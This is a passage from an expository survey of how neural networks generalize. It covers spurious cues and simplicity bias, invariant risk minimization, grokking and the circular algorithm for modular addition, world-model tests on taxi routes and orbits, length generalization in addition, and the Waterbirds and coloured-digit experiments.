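The model takes about 1,000 steps to get the exceptions right. Without the cue, it would classify every example correctly after the first step. Part of the delay comes from gradient starvation, in which examples that the model already classifies confidently have little influence on the weights. Once the cue's contribution reaches about 2.2, each of the 90 ordinary examples produces a gradient only a fifth as large as at the start, and these examples have done little to strengthen the core feature by then. Each exception produces a larger gradient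 than before, but there are only ten of them. When the cue is perfect, there are no exceptions to provide these larger gradients.

The example depends on the scale of the features. If the core feature were $y$ instead of $0.1y$, it would outweigh the cue from the first step, and the model would make no mistakes. In a deep network, the counterpart of scale is how easily the network can extract a feature from the raw input.

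### When the cue is simpler

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied features that differ in shape instead of scale. They measure a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. In the data for their theorem, one input is linear, with one class on each side of zero. A second input has three slabs, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides. Either input alone is enough to determine the label. The theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer soon learns to rely almost exclusively on the linear input, while its weights on the slab input hardly move from their random starting values.

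The first gradient step suggests why. If the outer class falls equally often on either side of the inner class, the average of label times slab input is zero, so the slab input contributes almost nothing to a hidden unit's first update. The result holds even when the linear input separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the slabs do, so scale cannot explain it.

Neural networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. Shah and colleagues trained networks on one linear input that could predict at most 95 percent of labels and many seven-slab inputs, in which the classes alternate across seven intervals, that each predicted all of them. The networks used only the linear input and got about 5 percent of test cases wrong. Without the linear input, the same kind of network learned the slabs and made no mistakes. A preference for simple functions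 helps to explain why networks generalize to data of the same kind as their training data, but here it caused avoidable errors on such data.

These datasets were built to separate simple from complex features, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that misleading cues in real data tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that earlier studies relied on semi-artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

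### When the core feature is simple too

Simplicity bias cannot fully explain why models use spurious cues, because they do so even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and is easy to learn. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study only such tasks and find two causes.

They call the first a statistical skew, and the linear example shows it. The cue gains weight early in training because it agrees with most labels, and further training removes its influence very slowly. In their theorem, the ratio of the cue's contribution to that of the core feature shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ with training time $t$, and it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. To show the effect in networks, they took images in which the cue agreed with the label half the time, then copied the agreeing images until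 they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies add no new points, so they leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but networks trained with them still relied more on the cue.

The second cause, a geometric skew, affects the maximum-margin solution itself. It arises because fitting many examples with the core features takes larger weights than fitting a few. Using the cue for the majority and the core features for the exceptions can therefore take smaller weights than using the core features for every example. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions without the cue, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples without it. If the cue takes the values $\pm 1$, its weight in the maximum-margin solution lies between $1-2\sqrt{r}$ and $1/r-1$. This weight is at least 0.8 when $r=0.01$ and cannot be positive when $r=1$. Nagarajan and colleagues observed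 that the required weights grow with the number of examples in two image collections, but did not explain why.

Sagawa and colleagues argued in 2020 that larger models can rely more on cues, and a similar comparison of weights shows how. Suppose the linear model gets 100 more inputs, each of which is 1 for a single training example and 0 for all others. These inputs imitate a large model's ability to change its answer on one example without affecting the rest. Maximizing the margin means minimizing the sum of the squared weights. Using only the core feature gives a sum of $10^2=100$. A weight of 1 on the cue fits the 90 ordinary cases, and a weight of size 2 on each exception's own input corrects the other 10, for a sum of $1+10\times 2^2=41$. The best mixture of all the inputs has a sum of about 27, with contributions of 0.27 from the core feature and 0.58 from the cue.

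The larger model fits all 100 training examples, as the small one does in the limit. But on a new exception, its private inputs are all zero and its sum is $0.27-0.58=-0.31$, so its answer is wrong. It has in effect learned the cue and memorized the exceptions. This is compatible with Wilson's report that larger networks seem biased toward more compressible solutions, because a simple cue with a short list of exceptions can also have a short description. The outcome depends on the numbers. If the core feature had the same scale as the cue, using it alone would require a weight of only 1, and the extra inputs would not lead the model to rely on the cue.

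### Keeping only stable relations

If the data come from several sources, differences between the sources may reveal which features are unreliable. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, is based on this idea. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as one per hospital. IRM then searches for a representation, a set of features computed from the input, for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

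Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 90 percent of cases at one hospital and 80 percent at another, while a core feature agrees in 75 percent at both. Each takes the values $\pm 1$, and their errors are independent. Under the logistic loss, the best weight for a feature that is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best weight for the cue is therefore 2.20 at the first hospital and 1.39 at the second, while the best weight for the core feature is 1.10 at both. IRM would drop the cue and keep the core feature, because no single weight for the cue is best at both hospitals. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both would produce a model that predicts the label from the cue whenever the two features disagree, because the cue is right more often overall (85 percent against 75 percent). If the cue agreed with the label in only 10 percent of cases at a third hospital,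 and the core feature still agreed in 75 percent, the ordinary model would be right 10 percent of the time and the IRM model 75 percent.

The method can fail when there are too few environments. Suppose a second cue, with independent errors, is right in 80 percent of cases at the first hospital and 90 percent at the second. Each cue's accuracy differs between the hospitals, but the sum of the two cues has the same relationship to the label at both. When the cues agree, the odds that they are right are $(0.9\times 0.8):(0.1\times 0.2)$, or 36 to 1, at both hospitals. When they disagree, the sum is zero and favours neither label. The sum therefore passes the IRM test and is more accurate than the core feature in training, but it fails if both cues reverse. It would fail the test if the training data included a third hospital where both cues were right 70 percent of the time. In general, each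 new environment adds a condition that a misleading combination of cues must meet, and each new cue adds a weight that can be adjusted to meet those conditions.

A large network can also pass the test by fitting every training example with a loss near zero, because it is then about as good as possible in every training environment, whatever features it uses. The enlarged linear model above would pass this way because it memorized its exceptions. The test can also reject a useful core feature. If blurrier scans at the second hospital lowered the core feature's accuracy from 75 to 70 percent, its best weight would differ between the hospitals too.

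Later methods change parts of the scheme. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one that infers the environments when they are unlabelled, and another that trains for stable performance across different levels of risk. However, an extensive comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that ordinary training on the pooled data may be as competitive as the specialized algorithms. Nagarajan and colleagues, who cite this comparison, take it as a sign that a substantial improvement is still missing, since ordinary training demonstrably fails even on their easy tasks.

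## Small models trained on tasks whose rule is known

For most real data, nobody can write down the function that a network should learn. So researchers choose a rule, generate examples from it and train small networks on them. They can then compute the right answer for any input, including kinds of input left out of training. They also know which intermediate results a network would have to compute to follow the rule.

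A common task is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$, as a clock does with hours. When $p$ is 113, there are only 12,769 possible problems, so a tester can check them all, and Kripke's puzzle about unchecked cases does not arise.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of the table for a mathematical operation and tested them on the rest. One operation was division modulo 97, where $x/y$ is the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about size or order. With half the table as training data, accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and came close to 100 percent only after about a million.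 They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

The delay before a model generalizes depends on the amount of training data. When models trained on about 25 to 30 percent of a table showing the results of combining rearrangements of five objects, each percentage point of the table removed from training increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 percent would multiply the time by five to eight. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other changes to training.

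Networks did not find the rule for every operation. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, networks trained on up to 95 percent of the table only memorized the training examples within the time allowed. Networks tended to need less data to generalize on symmetric operations such as $x+y$ than on similar asymmetric ones such as $x-y$.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that a one-layer transformer used for addition modulo 113 after it had grokked. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, so that $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi a/p$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn changes nothing, just as subtracting $p$ changes nothing in modular addition. The network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to

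$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{p},$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of $p$.

Take $p=7$, $a=5$ and $b=4$. The right answer is 2, the remainder of 9. The two angles are about 257.1 and 205.7 degrees, and their sum is 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn. That is the angle of the number 2. The network stores sines and cosines, not the angles themselves, so it finds the cosine of the sum from the identity

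$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which here gives $0.20-0.42=-0.22$. A similar identity gives a sine of 0.97. The last layer multiplies these two values by the cosine and sine of each candidate's angle and adds the products. For $c=2$ the result is $(-0.22)^2+0.97^2$, which is 1 apart from rounding.

With a single circle, the answers 1 and 3, which are next to the correct answer 2, also get fairly high scores. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies, with angles $2\pi ka/p$ for different whole numbers $k$, and adds the scores. The right answer gets the full score at every frequency, while each wrong answer's scores partly cancel when added. The table gives the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

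| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ only | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Sum for $k=1,2,3$ | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

For $p=113$, a single frequency (one circle) would score the right answer only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score −1.97.

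The researchers tested this account by changing the network. When they replaced 433 of its 512 hidden units with the formulas they had inferred, the loss rose by only 3 percent and accuracy did not change. When they kept only the hidden-layer terms that the account predicts, the loss fell by 77 percent. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. The circular pattern is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of some other method.

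They also tracked the method through training. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized, and removing the five frequencies did not hurt its training performance. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them hurt more and more, which means the network was coming to rely on the circular method, although its test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, while weight decay was clearing out the memorized solution. The sudden jump in test accuracy thus came at the end of a gradual change, most of which did not show up in test scores.

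### Why the general method wins late

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both fit the training data. One memorizes the data and the other computes the rule. The memorizing circuit appears first because the network learns it faster. Larger weights can lower the training loss by giving right answers higher scores, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Training therefore comes to favour the rule-computing circuit, which is more efficient: it produces higher scores from weights of the same overall size.

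The general circuit needs no larger weights when the training set grows, because it already gives the right answer on the new examples, while the memorizing circuit has to store them. The general circuit should therefore become more efficient than the memorizing one once the dataset passes some critical size. Varma and colleagues measured how large the weights had to be for each circuit to reach a given score. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on large datasets where nearly all of the output came from the circular method. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the others did not.

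The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned. The researchers trained networks on the full table until they made no mistakes, then continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the removed problems fell to nearly zero, although the networks had seen no new examples. The researchers call this "ungrokking". As predicted, the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. In another test, they trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six still had middling test accuracy long after they had fitted the training data. Ungrokking is the more telling result because it contradicts the idea that networks only need time to find the general solution, since these networks had already found it and then lost it.

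The account does not cover the million-step run by Power and colleagues, which used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, saw no grokking on modular addition without some form of regularization. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker. In linear models, for example, the maximum-margin result shows that training without weight decay slowly approaches the smallest weights that fit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that the circular solution also maximizes the margin, which makes the suggestion plausible.

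Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, propose a different cause of grokking. Plotted against the overall size of the weights, training loss typically looks like an L, low above some size, and test loss looks like a U, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data first and generalize only later, when its weights have shrunk into that range. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues regard this as the special case of their own theory where large starting weights slow down the general solution. They expect that something else slows it down in modular arithmetic.

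Others attribute grokking to spikes in the loss during training, or to a random walk among solutions that fit equally well. The steady growth of the circular method in Nanda's measurements is evidence against a random walk. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the same delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers or circuits. The paper suggests that grokking may occur in any model whose search is guided by both error and complexity. The competition between complexity and fit may therefore be general, and take the form of circuits in neural networks.

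The circular method has since been found in other kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, after training on sums whose numbers and answers were pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reviews earlier findings that changing the architecture or training settings can change the circuit a network learns for the same table. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes attempts to use this dependence to leave the network less freedom to memorize. One design limits the geometry of the activations, and another combines the two inputs without regard to order.

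### Tracking shuffled objects

Modular addition combines two inputs in one step. Following a series of changes is harder for a transformer, because its number of layers is fixed however long the series is. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to predict where objects end up after a sequence of shuffles, as in a shell game, and found that the models used two methods.

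The first method combines neighbouring shuffles into larger ones. Eight shuffles become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds, and the number of rounds grows only slowly with length. The second method starts with a heuristic based on parity. Each swap of two cups turns an even arrangement into an odd one or the reverse, so knowing whether the number of swaps is odd or even rules out half of the possible arrangements, leaving three of six when there are three cups. The model then uses a version of the first method to choose among the rest.

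Both methods can give right answers, but models that picked up the parity heuristic early in training built it into their later method and tended to generalize worse. A preliminary training task that encouraged or discouraged the heuristic could push models toward either method. Parity follows from the mathematics of shuffling and holds at any length, so it is not a spurious correlation. Evidently, a model that first learns a true but partial rule can still end up with a less robust method than a model that learns without it.

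### Taxi routes

A model can also do well because its test is easy. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

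In one experiment, transformers were trained on directions for trips through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some models were trained only on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and others on random walks. All of them almost always predicted a legal next turn. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of start and destination.

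Two further tests measured whether the models kept track of position. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different places, it should detect continuations that are legal from only one. The researchers also forced random legal detours during a trip. The detour columns in the table show the share of routes that remained valid when each turn had the stated chance of being replaced.

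| Training routes | Number of sequences | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart (recall) | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

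The shortest-route sequences average about 41 tokens, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips include one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which means a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that best fitted each model's routes. Even the map from the random-walk model contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. To check whether a few mistakes could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

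The tests are arguably unfair to the models trained on shortest routes. A turn counted as allowed only if the model gave it a probability above 1 percent, but a model that has learned this task well should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. These models' low scores therefore partly reflect the difference between predicting good routes and knowing all legal ones. This objection does not apply to the random-walk model, whose training data included turns of every kind. But that model still completed 97 percent of trips when half of its turns were overridden, so any errors in its map had little effect on navigation. The evidence that a map is missing is therefore strong for the shortest-route models as navigators, and mixed for the random-walk model.

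### Variety in the training data

The random-walk model had both the most data and the most varied data, so either could explain its advantage. But the traffic model had 11 times as many sequences as the shortest-route model and 17 times as many weights, and it handled detours no better. The random-walk model had only three times as many sequences as the traffic model and the same number of weights, so variety is the more likely cause of its advantage.

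In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied the number of training tasks. Each task was a linear function. The network was given several inputs with their noisy outputs and had to predict the output for another input, without any change to its weights. A network can do this by storing the training functions and choosing among them, or by fitting a new function to the examples. Suppose it was trained only on lines through zero with slopes 1 and 4, and is then given the input 2 with output 6. A network that stored the slopes would give most weight to 4 and predict about 20 for the input 5. Fitting a new line through zero gives a slope of 3 and a prediction of 15.

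With few training tasks, the networks behaved like the first kind and failed on new functions. Above a threshold number of tasks, their predictions resembled those of ridge regression, which fits a line with a penalty on large slopes, and they succeeded on functions they had never seen. Remembering the training functions would still have been the better strategy on the training tasks, so the switch was not simply the best response to the data. The switch resembles the one at the critical dataset size in grokking. Circuit efficiency may explain it, since storing more tasks takes more resources while a general procedure needs the same amount however many tasks there are. Singular learning theory also predicts a switch between solutions as data accumulate.

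### Planetary orbits

In physics, too, it is possible to predict well without knowing the underlying law. Kepler described the orbits of planets decades before Newton explained them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

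They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, the product of the sun's and planet's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers expected that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics would learn to predict the force from a few examples, but this model predicted it poorly. They also searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The formula was different for each sample, and three of the five did not include the distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

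The comparison model had an advantage, however. The force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its path depends on the sun's mass and hardly at all on its own. The transformer's data contained only positions, rounded to about 0.014 times the distance from the earth to the sun. A planet like Jupiter moves the sun by about a third of that distance, so the data contained little information about planetary masses. Even a model that applied Newton's laws perfectly could not have predicted the size of the force on an unfamiliar planet. The lack of information about mass does not explain why the dependence on distance also disappeared, because a model could have learned that dependence from positions alone.

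The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit followed Kepler's geometric laws. A model that had learned these laws could have predicted the orbits without representing forces. The odd formulas are weak evidence of what the model does compute, since a formula search applied to poor predictions may mostly describe their errors. The study does show that near-perfect prediction of orbits did not give this model a readily usable representation of force.

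Vafa and colleagues offer an explanation based on simpler tasks. They trained networks on an agent's moves along a line of up to five positions, and on games of Othello. When they fine-tuned the networks on new questions about these worlds, the networks tended to treat different states alike if the same next moves were legal in both. On a line of five positions, for example, all three inner positions allow a step left, a step right or no step. Training to predict the next move rewards a network for distinguishing states only as far as their differences affect which moves are legal, now or later. The network may store other differences in a form that is hard to reuse.

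### Sums longer than any in training

Adding ordinary numbers is a simple test of whether a learned procedure extends to larger cases. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned several language models to add numbers up to a fixed length. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, after training on numbers of up to 20 digits.

| Version | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
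|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With added numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| With column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 76 percent to zero with one or two extra digits, which shows that its method depended on the familiar lengths. Had it followed the rule with occasional slips, its accuracy would have fallen by a few percentage points. The numerical features describe each number by its size and by periodic functions that make its digits easy to read. The column positions, based on a method called Abacus, mark which digits belong to the same column. These positions do not specify how to carry, so Barman and colleagues attribute the improvement from them to an inductive bias. The version with numerical features had more direct help, because its training also rewarded internal states from which the carries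 could be predicted.

Training on intermediate steps also helped in a task that asked whether every number in a sequence was positive. Models trained to update a running answer after each number succeeded on longer sequences than models trained only on final answers, but both failed once the sequences were long enough.

A different test supplied the rule for addition in the prompt and asked for every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, got 90 percent of five-digit sums right and 39 percent of 35-digit sums. Independent errors at a constant rate per digit would leave about 48 percent right at 35 digits, so this decline is much closer to accumulated error than to a collapse. But only 24 of the model's 90 correct five-digit sums had a correct sequence of states. It evidently reached many of its answers in some other way, and checking only the final sums would have missed this.

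*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a far larger extension, in which a network that learned addition from numbers of up to 16 digits made no errors with a million digits. The network is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly update by one shared rule, each affected only by its neighbours, until nothing changes. The cells settle into discrete states, which keeps small numerical errors from building up.

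Each column of a sum involves two digits and an incoming carry, which makes only 200 combinations, and short training problems can contain them all. With this design, a million-digit sum is out-of-distribution as a whole, but each of its local steps is familiar. The result, if it holds up, shows that a network can learn a carry rule that works at any length. It does not show that a network would discover on its own that addition is local, because Wei built this into the architecture.

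Wei also argues that any accuracy below 100 percent proves that a model has not learned the rule, but this is too strict, since people who know column addition make mistakes in long sums. The pattern of errors is better evidence. A model that follows a general procedure may make more mistakes as the sums get longer, but its accuracy would not suddenly collapse just past the training range unless it could not represent the longer numbers.

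### From small models to large ones

Small models are most useful for showing what can happen. In the modular-addition networks, gradient descent replaced memorized answers with an exact algorithm, and the test score showed no sign of the change for thousands of steps. These results don't establish how often the same thing happens in large models. Varma and colleagues expect grokking to be sharp only when an efficient circuit that is learned slowly competes with an inefficient one that is learned quickly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on. These probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned, so the model's general abilities could emerge gradually or at different times.

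Failures in small models are harder to generalize from, because they may depend on the settings of one experiment. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied scaling laws, the formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and its amount of data. They found that the laws held for models with as few as four million weights, but only after extensive tuning of the learning rate and similar settings. No law was visible with four combinations of settings per model size, and an accurate one required 256. Smaller models were also more sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best result was 7.9 percent at four million weights and 28.1 percent at 134 million. A small network that fails to learn a rule may therefore have failed because of its settings rather than its size.

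These laws concern loss, and a model's loss does not show how it solves a task. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were trained on the same data. They therefore limit their advice to experiments that change the model and keep the data fixed, and say that experiments on the data probably need other techniques. The taxi models were trained on different data, and they responded very differently to a detour even though their scores for legal turns were nearly identical.

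## Experiments with misleading cues in the training data

Researchers can control a cue that accompanies the answer even when nobody can write down the rule for the answer itself, as when telling two kinds of bird apart in photographs. They build a training set in which the cue usually agrees with the label, then test the network on examples where the two disagree. Each combination of label and cue forms a group, and the main score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. Average accuracy can be high even if the network fails on the groups where cue and label disagree, because those groups are rare in the training data.

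### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds image collection by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
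| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these images, or 95 percent, correctly. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. On new images with the same mix of groups it scored 97.3 percent, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0 percent. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the training set, so a network could get all of them wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

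The network correctly classified every training image in its worst group but misclassified 40 percent of new images from that group. It must have memorized some of the exceptions, as the enlarged linear model did with its private inputs. When the researchers stopped training early, average accuracy was already 93.8 percent, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7 percent. The network was then classifying almost entirely by background, and it learned something about the birds only later.

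An experiment with celebrity portraits gave a similar result. The task was to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 94.8 percent, but only 41.1 percent in the worst group.

### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues tested their method, IRM, on handwritten digits, using the same percentages as the hospital example above. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or not. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75 percent of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label in 80 percent of cases in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test environment.

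| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (expected) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone (expected) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

As in the hospital example, the best rule on the pooled training data follows the cue and is right 85 percent of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4 percent, so it had presumably also memorized some of the randomly flipped labels.

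Colour is the better predictor in this training data, so even a learner with no simplicity bias would use it. The failure of ordinary training here therefore shows less about networks than the failure on Waterbirds, where the network relied on the background even though the bird was the more reliable predictor.

IRM did not succeed on every version of the task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried it on another set of coloured digits, with two ways of dividing the data into environments, and found it no better than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the two features, so that colour was stable and shape misleading. The two versions are the same problem in abstract terms, but a failure of IRM showed up more clearly in the swapped one. The outcome therefore depends on how the network processes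 colour and shape, as well as on the percentages.

### What makes a cue win

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90 percent of the time and a cue that was right less often, then made the cue more available by multiplying it by a larger number. Some use of a cue is often justified, so they measured the effect by comparing each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

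When the cue was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though the cue was less predictive. This bias toward the cue was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with a nonlinear operation between layers than in linear ones, which had little. Scale mattered a great deal in the earlier linear example because many settings of the weights classified every training example correctly, and scale influenced which of them training approached. In Hermann's data, by contrast, the classes overlap, so a linear model has one best combination of the two features, and rescaling a feature only rescales its weight.

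A theorem in the same paper describes the trade-off for a very wide network with one hidden layer, under several approximations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has $\mu=1.28$, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has $\mu=1.04$, so the network is more sensitive to the less accurate feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

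In images, the area a feature covers works like scale. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and the network was biased towards the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. With Waterbirds images, they found that enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds whose background suggested the wrong answer.

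Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, followed the order of learning on Waterbirds. They cut the training images into bird and background and fed each part to the network separately during training. Its output responded to the background much sooner. Their theorem gives a condition for this order in a simplified model. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples has a cue that agrees with the label, the network learns the cue first when

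$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the cue and the core feature. The factor $2\alpha-1$ is the average of label times cue, which was 0.8 in the linear example. For Waterbirds, $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the network learns the background first unless the bird's features are at least 90 percent as strong.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In all these experiments, a person chose the cue and knew it was misleading. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied cues that nobody had chosen. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make a network give a different answer. Researchers had usually assumed that such changes exploit meaningless quirks of a particular network.

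The researchers took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so that nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent, the new network scored 63.3 percent when the false labels were chosen at random.

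In a second version, each category received the label of the next one, so every dog might be labelled a horse. A network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs horses and get every test image wrong. The new network still classified 43.7 percent of the test images correctly, which means that for a large share of them, the faint patterns outweighed everything a person would look at.

These patterns predict the labels of new photographs, so they are not accidents of one training set or one network. Whether they are spurious depends on which conditions "in general" covers. They are good evidence in photographs that nobody has tampered with, but they fail when someone can alter the pixels. Similarly, the background in Waterbirds can be good evidence, since real ducks spend much of their time on water and a birdwatcher could reasonably use that fact. The word "spurious" therefore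 describes how a feature's relation to the label differs between two distributions, rather than the feature itself. A pattern is not spurious just because people cannot see it or would not choose to use it.

The experiment shows that faint patterns are enough to classify many photographs. It does not show what share of an ordinary network's answers depends on them, but the share is not negligible, since tiny alterations to a photograph can change those answers.

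### Word overlap and a hundred copies of BERT

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. MultiNLI is a large collection of such pairs. People wrote its contradictions on request, often by adding a word such as "never" or "nothing", so a model can use these words as a cue for contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 206,175 MultiNLI pairs. It scored 82.5 percent on average and 65.7 percent in the worst group.

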